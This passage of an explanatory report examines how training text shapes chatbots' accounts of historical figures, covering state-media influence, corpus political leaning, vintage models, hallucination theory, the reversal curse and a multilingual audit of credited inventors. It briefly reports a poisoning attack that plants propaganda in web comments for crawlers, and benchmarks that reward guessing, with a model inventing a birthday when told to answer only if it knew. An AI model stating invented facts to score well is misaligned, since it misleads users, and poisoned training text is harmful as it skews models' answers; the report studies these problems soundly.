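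Waight and colleagues say that no single piece of their evidence is decisive and that each has other, possibly more benign, explanations, but they argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any rival explanation. That seems reasonable for leaders and institutions that state media cover every day. Applying it to long-dead figures is an extrapolation, but the team's conditions for strong influence help to judge it. They expect the most influence from an institution that produces a great deal of text, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training text and largely confined to one country. A government with an official biography of a national founder could meet all these conditions, particularly if schools, museums and newspapers repeat its account.

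Institutions other than censors may also shape models' answers. In a smaller study of 41 national vaccine schedules, the team found signs that public health agencies influence answers in their own languages. A national academy that has always credited one inventor could presumably do the same.

### Political leaning across whole training collections

State media are only one source of training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the political leaning of entire training collections. The researchers chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose developers had released their training data. They took a large sample of English documents from each collection. Two language models, with one as tie-breaker, then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

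| Collection | Use | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Post-training on example answers, OLMo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
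| DPO mix | Post-training on preferred answers, OLMo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Over 90 per cent of the documents in every collection were neutral, which here mostly means unrelated to politics. The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining data, but its political text leaned further left. The sorting missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real ratios of left to right may be higher.

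The team then compared text and models on eight policy issues, among them migration, welfare and the environment. For the text, they calculated

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) ÷ (documents in favour + documents against)

With 300 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 100 against, the stance would be (300 − 100)/400, or 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, in varied wordings, and the researchers averaged its agreement or disagreement.

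The correlation between the stances in the data and in the models averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was already 0.92 before post-training and reached 0.96 after training on example answers. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The pattern was therefore present in most of the base models, which agrees with what Yahia and colleagues found for social stereotypes.

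Each correlation rests on only eight points, one for each issue, and the margins of error are wide. For Falcon 2, the plausible range ran from 0.46 to 0.98. It is also hard to link a model to its own data, because the four pretraining collections agreed with one another at an average of 0.96. A model's stances would therefore probably also correlate with a collection it had never trained on. Ceron and colleagues call their findings associative, not causal, and say the findings do not show that changing the data would change a model proportionally.

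This study's results concern policies rather than people. A model that favours higher welfare spending may describe Margaret Thatcher more coldly than a neutral historian would, but the study did not test this.

### Removing, adding and reweighting documents

If the training text causes a slant, a developer can try to change the text, and the most familiar method is filtering. A developer could drop whole outlets, perhaps starting from a list such as the dataset of state media in 136 countries discussed below in connection with retrieval. But in CulturaX that would have missed most of the documents with state-coordinated wording, since 88 per cent of them came from outside known government and news sites.

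Even a trusted site can contain planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can use public comment sections to put propaganda on other people's pages, where web crawlers may collect it. The paper also introduced a way to estimate how much of it would remain in the training text after a developer cleans the data.

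Filtering by wording could use the matching method from the CulturaX search and would catch more, but it would also remove accurate information. It would remove up to 24 per cent of the documents on some political subjects, including the dates, offices and places they contain. A model with less slant about Deng might then make more false statements about him. Waight and colleagues also cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training text without harming a model's quality.

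The general cleaning that developers already do seems to have little effect on political leaning. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, but its left-to-right ratio is 1.66, compared with 1.77 for Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues found that the less curated collections differed in the strength of their leaning on foreign and economic policy, but not in its direction. A developer who wants to change the slant on a subject would have to filter for that subject.

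Filtering also cannot restore what censors kept off the web. To do that, a developer has to add documents, such as memoirs published abroad, court records or translated scholarship. The Llama experiment shows that adding a modest number of documents can change a model's answers, at least late in training. But it used only state news and ordinary web pages, and did not test whether adding critical or scholarly accounts would move the answers back. The ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable to the government, so a developer should expect side effects from any large addition and test for them.

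Reweighting keeps every document but makes some count more than others, usually by repeating them. In the example of a hundred documents about the inventor of radio, ninety name Marconi and ten name Popov. If each Popov document appears w times, then

Popov's share = 10w ÷ (10w + 90)

The share is 10 per cent with w = 1, 25 per cent with w = 3, and 50 per cent with w = 9. Real models would follow these shares only roughly. Repetition also has a drawback. Models memorise more of the text that appears often in their training data, so nine copies of ten pages would also teach the model the phrasing and mistakes in those pages. How often a fact must appear before a model reliably gets it right is a separate question, which matters most for little-documented people.

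### Models trained only on old text

Some recent models are trained only on text written up to a chosen date, an extreme form of data curation. They are a natural test of how far the training text determines the answer. A model trained on no text from after 1913 cannot have learned that Marconi joined the Fascist party in 1923, however it is rewarded in post-training.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The team also built a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but trained it on present-day web pages. The project's download page, talkie-lm, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens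 from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent of that text comes from digitised books in Harvard's library.

Other such models exist in several languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does the same for classical Chinese. *Wieszcz-XIX* also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and 80 billion tokens of training text. *Lüshi-1840* excludes MonadGPT from this group because its maker gave a modern model further training on old text, and a model built that way keeps its modern knowledge.

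To test whether a cutoff holds, researchers measure how improbable a model finds short descriptions of dated events. The score is

bits per byte = −log₂ p(description) ÷ length of the description in bytes

Luo and colleagues tested several models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They measured how hard each description was for a model to predict, in bits per byte, with higher scores meaning harder. A 100-byte description that a model gives a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, for example, scores 1.2. For models trained on old text, scores rose for events after the training cutoff, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, they stayed comparatively flat. Changing the training text changed what the models could predict about the past, which supports the idea that the training text limits what a model can answer.

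These tests cover events and general ability, not how models describe people. Levine and colleagues compared their twin models on language, arithmetic and knowledge, but the same pair could show how much the corpus alone changes a description of a person. A researcher could give both base models the opening "Leopold II, King of the Belgians, was" many times and score the continuations for slant and for whether they mention the Congo. Both the king's defenders and campaigners against him published in English before 1913, so an old corpus might still include accounts of the deaths in the Congo.

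Any difference between talkie and its modern twin would reflect scanning errors and genre as well as the opinions of the period. The software used to scan old text misreads letters. In controlled tests by Levine and colleagues, training on such scans was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. The modern twin also trained on web pages, while talkie trained on books, newspapers, patents and law reports.

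Text from after the cutoff dates also gets into the training data. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove documents with anachronisms, yet talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. Typical causes are modern introductions to old books and wrongly dated files. This is discouraging for filtering as a remedy for bias, because a slant is much harder to define than a date. If traces of the 1930s get through a filter designed to exclude them, traces of an official view of Mao probably would too.

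A training cutoff also doesn't make a model reflect a single year. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie, when asked for the current US president, might answer Herbert Hoover or James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Its description of Napoleon would likewise mix judgments from many decades, so it could not represent what people thought in 1930.

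Post-training can reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude to score talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. An earlier, smaller version answered in lists of points after this process. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influences out by allowing only answers made up of words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus common function words. The base models are safer for comparing historical figures because they have not been post-trained.

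Even a perfect cutoff would not make a model fairer. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its sources and can produce offensive text. On Broadstreet's *History LLMs* page, the project's University of Zurich researchers say they want to reconstruct what people in the past believed. A period's prejudices about a colonial subject or a foreign ruler are part of the evidence for that purpose, but a chatbot that answers schoolchildren's questions would need later scholarship to correct those prejudices.

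### What retraining costs

The computing needed to train a model rises roughly with its number of weights times the number of training tokens. Talkie needed about three times as much computing as TypewriterLM, whose training went through its corpus about two and a half times. GPT-6 Astra's training text is at least 38 times as long as talkie's, and the model probably has many more weights. Waight and colleagues considered training many models from scratch on different mixes of documents but rejected the idea as prohibitively expensive.

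To keep costs down, the researchers chose a model small enough for a single high-end graphics processor and used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues found that efficient pretraining can produce useful models from modest historical collections. These models are good enough for studying how language changes over time, which is a narrower task than answering any question about any ruler.

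A company may have to wait for its next model to correct a flaw in the training text. Developers train new models regularly, so changing the documents for the next one adds the cost of selecting and checking them but not of a whole training run. Fully retraining a model already in use for the sake of a few biographies would make no commercial sense. Further pretraining is cheaper but may not be enough. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites a 2022 study of eight tasks in which it only partly repaired models' performance on text from outside their training period.

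### Who decides what counts as balanced

Every method of curation requires somebody to choose a target, and each choice produces a different model, none of them neutral. For the invention of radio, a developer could weight the claimants by how often web pages name them, which favours Marconi. Giving Marconi, Popov, Lodge and Tesla equal weight would overstate some claims. Following current historians of technology may be better, though they disagree too.

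Removing official text can also bias a model. The Soviet government promoted Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio. A filter that deleted everything resembling Soviet publicity would also delete accurate descriptions of his receiver, and might leave the model with little text about him.

Ceron and colleagues found a left-leaning majority in the data but do not recommend equal amounts of left and right. They consider complete political neutrality impossible, and warn that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defenses of Nazism. The same objection applies to biographies of Hitler or Leopold, where equal numbers of admiring and critical documents would misrepresent the historical record.

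At present, the companies mostly set the standard themselves. Anthropic has reported a score of 94 per cent for political even-handedness, but Fortune (2026) notes that the score comes from Anthropic's own evaluation. Governments also want to influence the standard. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing has launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data, which could shape the worldview of models built elsewhere. A developer short of good Chinese text might use such data for convenience and unintentionally adopt its account of Mao.

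Before companies correct a model, Waight and colleagues want them to make their training data visible, and Ceron and colleagues want them to document the data's composition so that outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to its source. For historical figures, publishing the rules for removing or repeating documents, with examples of what each rule affected, would help more than a list of contents. A historian who saw that a filter had deleted most Russian accounts of Popov could then object before the company trained its next model.

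## Why little-documented people get false facts

A chatbot may give a false birth date for a fifteenth-century bishop simply because its training text contains the true one once, or never. Such errors involve no slant for or against anyone, but they affect some people more than others because the historical record is uneven.

Koch, Stojkoski and Hidalgo (2025), in *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning*, counted about 237,000 Wikipedia biographies of people born between 1100 and 1900 who had an identifiable occupation and an article in at least two languages. Of these, 77.9 per cent were of people who lived in Europe or North America, which held 18.75 per cent of the world's population in 1820. By this rough comparison, people there were about 15 times as likely as people elsewhere to have such a biography. The researchers used the biographies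 to estimate past incomes, but left out the rest of the world because its coverage was too thin.

Somebody whom Wikipedia barely mentions probably has little coverage in other sources of training text too. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ranked trivia questions by how many documents were relevant to the answer in each of five English collections, including Wikipedia. The rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

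### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason why a base model would "hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods, even if every document it trained on were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know".

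Some facts about a person are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work them out from other facts. A model can infer that a bishop of Lincoln in 1450 was a man and a Catholic, because all such bishops were, but it cannot infer his birthday. If the training text lacks the date, the best prediction gives all 365 days equal probability, and a date drawn from it will be wrong 364 times in 365. A base model gives a date anyway, because biographies usually include one rather than a note that the date is unknown.

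To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and Vempala borrowed a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20 per cent. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, called the singleton rate, indicates how many more facts the text lacks altogether. For a group of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

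error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of facts that appear only once, divided by N, and E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match real frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent of those days. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model miscalibrated in this way could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities.

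Suppose that 200 of 1,000 minor bishops have birth dates that appear only once in the training data. The formula divides those 200 by the total number of mentions, not by the number of bishops, so the singleton rate depends on how often the other dates appear. If 400 of the other bishops have two mentions each and 400 have none, there are 1,000 mentions and the rate is 20 per cent. If the other 800 have five mentions each, there are 4,200 mentions and the rate is about 5 per cent. The theory does not imply that the model will be wrong about the 200 themselves, since it has at least seen their dates. They indicate how many questions will concern bishops whose dates it has not seen.

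The bishops illustrate the tendency, but the group is too small for the formula to guarantee anything, because with 1,000 mentions the third term is larger than 1. With 100 million mentions of birth dates, that term shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points and the guarantee becomes useful.

The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact is written in only one way, that the facts are independent of one another, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or states a fact in several ways. A user who asks mainly about obscure bishops would also get more errors than the formula suggests. However, real birth dates are not wholly arbitrary. The year a bishop took office narrows down his year of birth, so a model might get the decade right even if it gets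 the day wrong. No record survives of the exact birth dates of many medieval people, including Dante, so any exact date a model gives for them is invented.

Later work has treated the result more as a tendency than as a formula for calculation. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to fit exact coefficients, but these varied considerably with the model's type, its size and the data, so they kept to the qualitative relationship. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

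A bigger collection would not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are common and most are rare, the share of items that appear only once often stays about the same as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can leave only one copy of a fact that had several.

The argument does not explain everything chatbots make up. Titles of books and articles usually appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent them. Chatbots have still invented titles, as well as court cases. In one instance, lawyers paid a $5,000 fine for citing invented cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model's limited capacity may explain such errors. A chatbot's citation of a non-existent biography of a bishop may therefore have a different cause from a mistake about his birthday.

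### Tests that reward a guess

All this applies to base models. An assistant can decline to answer, and a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Yet assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

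Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right that a bishop died in 1471, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained an invented fact.

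They propose that each question should state how confident the model has to be. With a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of one half, a wrong answer costs a full point, so the guess about 1471 would now score 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 on average, and the model would do better to decline.

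The arithmetic is sound, but the paper does not measure how much developers' pursuit of test scores changes what chatbots write. Since the paper's publication, Artificial Analysis has penalised wrong guesses in its hallucination rate, while Epoch AI has begun inviting guesses in its instructions. Developers can also train a model to give only the year when its confidence in the day is low, rather than guess the full date or decline to answer.

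### How many documents a fact needs

Experiments show that accuracy rises gradually as a fact appears in more training documents, whereas the singleton argument only separates facts that appear once from facts that appear more often. Kandpal and colleagues searched the public training text of language models for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000.

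The count is crude, because in a sample of 300 of these documents, only a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something useful. But counting documents that merely named the person predicted accuracy less well. For answers that appeared alongside the subject fewer than five times, the subject's fame did not predict accuracy at all. A chatbot that is reliable about Marconi's Nobel Prize can therefore be unreliable about who taught him at school.

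Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who were given the background text for a second set of questions did best on the rare ones. The team then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the first model had also done badly on them. This is direct evidence that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, though it comes from one small model.

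Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. They extended BLOOM's trend and got more than a quintillion weights (10¹⁸), although their introduction gives a quadrillion, a thousand times fewer. Both figures are far beyond any model in use, yet scores on difficult factual questions have climbed steeply since 2022, so the estimate probably holds only for models trained as BLOOM was. More encouragingly, they found that giving the model a relevant page helped most with rare facts, which supports the use of retrieval.

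Overall scores can hide the problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of the field by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), argues that the usual tests obscure how models perform on rare knowledge. Suppose a test has 900 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure ones. A model that gets 90 per cent of the first group right and 20 per cent of the second scores 83 per cent overall. The audit of national leaders described earlier found almost no gap in English between Africa and Europe, but such leaders are among the best-documented people in any country, so the result reveals little about a provincial governor or a local saint.

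### Facts stored in one wording

The number of documents is not the only factor either. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using 100,000 invented people. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained a small model from scratch on only these biographies, repeating them hundreds of times until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. Then they trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

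| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6 |

When trained on a single biography of each person, the model could reproduce the text but could not answer questions about it. Birth dates were a partial exception. It got 33 per cent of them right, because the date always came straight after the name. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal state to find out why. With only one version, the state held almost no information about the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had tied each fact to the sentences before it instead of to the person. With five varied versions, they could read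 all six facts from the internal state as soon as the person's name appeared.

This is a problem for a bishop whose life survives in one dictionary entry, even if hundreds of websites have copied the entry. It is also a reason not to reweight by repetition, which only adds copies of the same wording. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, but the model could add false statements about real people to the training text. In one of their own examples, they gave a Llama model a few facts about an invented Procter & Gamble employee and asked for a short biography, and Llama added a vice-presidency, a husband and three children.

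Unlike this experiment, real training collections include well-documented people, whose biographies can help a model recall facts about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although those people's own biographies had not changed. In a version with more natural prose, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities how to attach facts to names. Adding general English text instead did not help, so the benefit depended on the two groups having similar biographies. A model would presumably recall facts about a minor bishop with a conventional encyclopedia entry more accurately after training on similar entries for better-known bishops. Those entries might help much less with a ruler whose deeds survive in praise poems or king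 lists.

Mixing questions and answers into pretraining also worked, giving 86.6 per cent accuracy with only one biography per person. The later paper *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of invented biographies and treats varied wording as essential to learning a fact properly.

A model may fail to recall a person's name even after seeing a fact about them in many wordings, if all of them put the name before the description. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave GPT-3 further training on sets of 30 invented facts, with each fact in 30 paraphrases. After training on sentences such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, it almost never could, and the right name was no more probable than a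 random one.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. They call this result tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training text. A model might likewise name Marconi's mother, Annie Jameson, but fail to name Annie Jameson's famous son. The effect would be strongest for people recorded as somebody's wife, mother or assistant, because most sentences about them start with the better-known person.

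The fault lies more in the training method than in language models themselves. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a model with a different training objective scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero, and that a modified form of further training raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. None of these experiments used current commercial models, which may have seen far more facts in both orders. A model can also easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt, so retrieval avoids the problem if the search finds the right page.

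### Names that a model half recognises

Rare facts are so hard to learn that a well-trained assistant should decline to answer questions about obscure people, but it sometimes answers anyway. Two studies of what happens inside models help explain why.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two small Gemma 2 models from Google about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate signals, to look for signals that distinguish the two groups. Across all four categories, they found that one signal was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown names.

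When the team next strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smaller model refused nearly every question, including one about a famous player. Removing the signal made refusals much rarer. The model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the team strengthened the "known" signal. These effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The signals controlled refusals in the assistant even though the team had found them in the base model, which suggests that post-training uses an existing mechanism for a new purpose.

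Spelling can also affect which signal a name sets off. "Michael Jordan" set off the known signal, while "Michael Joordan" set off the unknown one. Historical names often have several spellings, especially when they come from another script, so a chatbot might answer about a person under one spelling and decline under another, though Ferrando and colleagues did not test this.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but signals for a familiar name switch that default off. It declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When the researchers activated the "known answer" signals, it replied that Batkin played chess. The same error can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The default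 then switches off, and the model produces a plausible answer.

This would make chatbots most likely to invent facts about people whose names are familiar but whose lives are barely recorded, such as a bishop who appears in dozens of lists of those who attended a church council, with no account of his life. A chatbot would decline to answer about a completely unfamiliar name and answer correctly about a famous one. The idea fits both studies, but neither tested historical figures, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation inside the model. A historian could test the idea by comparing answers about people with many mentions but few recorded facts to answers about people who are hardly mentioned.

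### When the common version is false

Unlike in the cases so far, more documents can mean more errors when a famous person is the subject of a popular myth. Marie Antoinette almost certainly never said "let them eat cake". Rousseau told the story about an unnamed princess in a book he was writing when Marie Antoinette was still a child in Austria. A base model that matched its training text would repeat the myth about as often as the text does. The singleton argument predicts hardly any errors here, because the story appears on thousands of pages, but that prediction assumes the training text is true.

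The model might retain nothing from ten documents about the remark, but from ten thousand it would learn to associate the remark strongly with the queen, and her familiar name would not prompt a refusal. Kandpal and colleagues' measure does not account for accuracy either, since it counts any page that names both the queen and the cake as relevant.

Kalai and Vempala note that other researchers call mistakes copied from training text "imitative falsehoods". Kalai and colleagues consider such copying too obvious to need a theorem. They cite studies in which models reproduced these mistakes, and others in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They give no error rates for myths about historical people, so the size of the problem is unclear. The best-known myths are probably the least dangerous now, because so many pages debunk them. A legend about a national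 founder seems more likely to survive if every schoolbook in one language repeats it and few scholars have corrected it in that language.

Asking the same question several times can help distinguish the two kinds of error. A model tends to give different answers when it lacks a fact, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, but to repeat a myth it has learned. Researchers already use such inconsistency to detect hallucinations. The test isn't conclusive, because at a low temperature a model may repeat the same guess. The kind of error matters when choosing a remedy. A few accurate documents in fresh wording could correct a bishop's birth date, while more pages about Marie Antoinette would help only if they contradicted the story.

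## Which figures chatbots name and how they rank them

A model may have learned a lot about Alexander Popov and still leave him out of an account of radio. Guey and colleagues' audit of disputed inventions is the most detailed count of which historical people chatbots name.

### Rival inventors in twelve languages

The team chose 21 inventions and discoveries, from movable type to insulin. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) served as a control because its claimants were all English speakers, so the language of the question should make little difference. For each invention or discovery, the team wrote an open question ("Who invented the telephone?") and others that offered two names in both orders ("Was it Bell or Meucci?"). Translation into twelve languages brought the total to 1,380 questions. In June 2026 the team put every question five times to eleven models, with no system prompt and at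 a temperature of 0.7, and collected 75,896 usable answers.

Model judges recorded which claimants each answer named. When two judges read the same answers, they agreed on 98.4 per cent of these decisions. Identifying names is much easier than rating how slanted an answer is, but the team had not yet checked the results against human readers.

In 4.6 per cent of answers, the chatbot credited one person as settled fact and named no rival. Another 34.9 per cent put one person first but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and 60.5 per cent treated the credit as open. The share that named no rival varied widely between inventions. It was highest for insulin, at 23.6 per cent, with answers usually omitting the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu, whose competitor Frederick Banting is far better known in English. It was 16.2 per cent for the liquid-fuel rocket, 10 per cent for the aeroplane, 0.8 per cent for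 radio and zero for calculus.

Answers left out all rivals 11.2 per cent of the time when the question was open, and 3.1 per cent of the time when it offered two names. Only 252 of the 1,380 questions were open, so the overall figure of 4.6 per cent mostly reflects cases where the user already knows of a rival. A pupil who asks an open question, such as who discovered insulin, is more likely to get a single name.

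Grok 4.3 left out all rivals most often, in 11.5 per cent of its answers, and GLM-5.1 least often, in 0.7 per cent. Guey and colleagues attribute part of this spread to short answers, which have less room for rivals. But Qwen3.6-plus, which averaged about 1,300 tokens an answer, left out all rivals more often (10.3 per cent) than GPT-5.3, which averaged about 200 tokens (3.2 per cent).

The table shows how often answers named each person when the question was in the language of the nation that claims him, and when it was in any of the other eleven languages. The last column counts forms of national commemoration, from 0 to 8.

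| Claimant | Language | In that language (%) | In other languages (%) | Commemoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85 | 48 | 8 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98 | 79 | 5 |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81 | 66 | 6 |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71 | 59 | 0 |
| Bürgi (logarithms) | German | 98 | 88 | 0 |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89 | 83 | 6 |
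| Scheele (oxygen) | Swedish | 86 | 87 | 5 |
| Paulescu (insulin) | Romanian | 68 | 69 | 3 |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99 | 98 | 8 |
| Bell (telephone) | English | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Newton (calculus) | English | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Popov's gap of 37 percentage points is almost twice the next largest. His figures also combine the two forms of question. In each language, 14 of the 15 questions about radio offered two names, sometimes including his, so his 48 per cent doesn't measure how often chatbots name him when asked only "Who invented the radio?" Guey and colleagues conclude that less dominant claimants gain most from their own language. Most of them do, but Scheele and Paulescu gain nothing. The three MRI claimants, for whom the team expected no effect, gained 2 to 4 points in English, so a gap as small as Meucci's six points is weak evidence on its own.

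### What the odds ratio means

The team used a logistic regression to estimate how language affects the chance that an answer names a given person. The model controlled for the length of the answer, the form of the question, the person's commemoration at home and how much he dominates writing about the invention. Asking in a claimant's own language multiplied the odds of naming him by 1.80, with a plausible range of 1.33 to 2.43.

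Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Somebody who appears in half of all answers has odds of 1, and multiplying them by 1.8 raises his share to 1.8/2.8, or 64 per cent. Somebody who already appears in 98 per cent has odds of 49, and the same multiplication raises his share only to 98.9 per cent. This is one reason Newton's and Bell's shares hardly change. The average effect across all claimants was 6.3 percentage points.

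The result held up in several checks. Dropping any one invention left the odds ratio between 1.48 and 1.93. The ratio was 1.49 among claimants whose national language uses the Latin alphabet, so the judges' difficulty with names in other scripts cannot explain the result. For open questions alone, it rose to 3.01. Answers in a claimant's language were slightly shorter than other answers, so length does not explain why they named him more often.

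The commemoration count covers holidays, currency, stamps, statues, museum exhibits, textbooks, named institutions and official campaigns. Popov has all eight. Each additional form multiplied the effect of language by about 1.11, so the effect would be about 2.3 times as strong for a person with all eight forms as for a person with none. But the multiplier could plausibly be as low as 1.01, and there are clear exceptions to the pattern. Choe Yun-ui and Jost Bürgi both gained about ten points with no recorded commemoration, while Carl Wilhelm Scheele has five forms and gained nothing.

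Guey and colleagues treat commemoration as a rough sign of how much a nation writes about a person in its language. The length of the person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question explained little of the effect, but one article poorly represents all the schoolbooks, news and forum posts that a model may have trained on.

The audit cannot show whether the effect comes from the language of the question or the language of the answer. The models replied in the language of the question 99.2 per cent of the time, because the prompt did not require a different one. Russian words in the question may make Popov's name more probable. The effect may instead build up as the model writes, if each Russian word in the answer makes the words that tend to follow it in Russian text more probable. A researcher could separate the two by asking the question in Russian and in English, and requiring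 answers in both languages to each version.

If the language of the question causes the bias, a developer could correct it by translating the question into several languages and combining the names that come up. If the language of the answer causes it, the model would also have to draft answers in those languages.

### Women and people outside the West

The invention audit reveals almost nothing about women. For the discovery of HIV, for example, its published results can't show whether chatbots omit Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, who shared a Nobel Prize with Luc Montagnier for the discovery, because they track Montagnier and Robert Gallo but not her.

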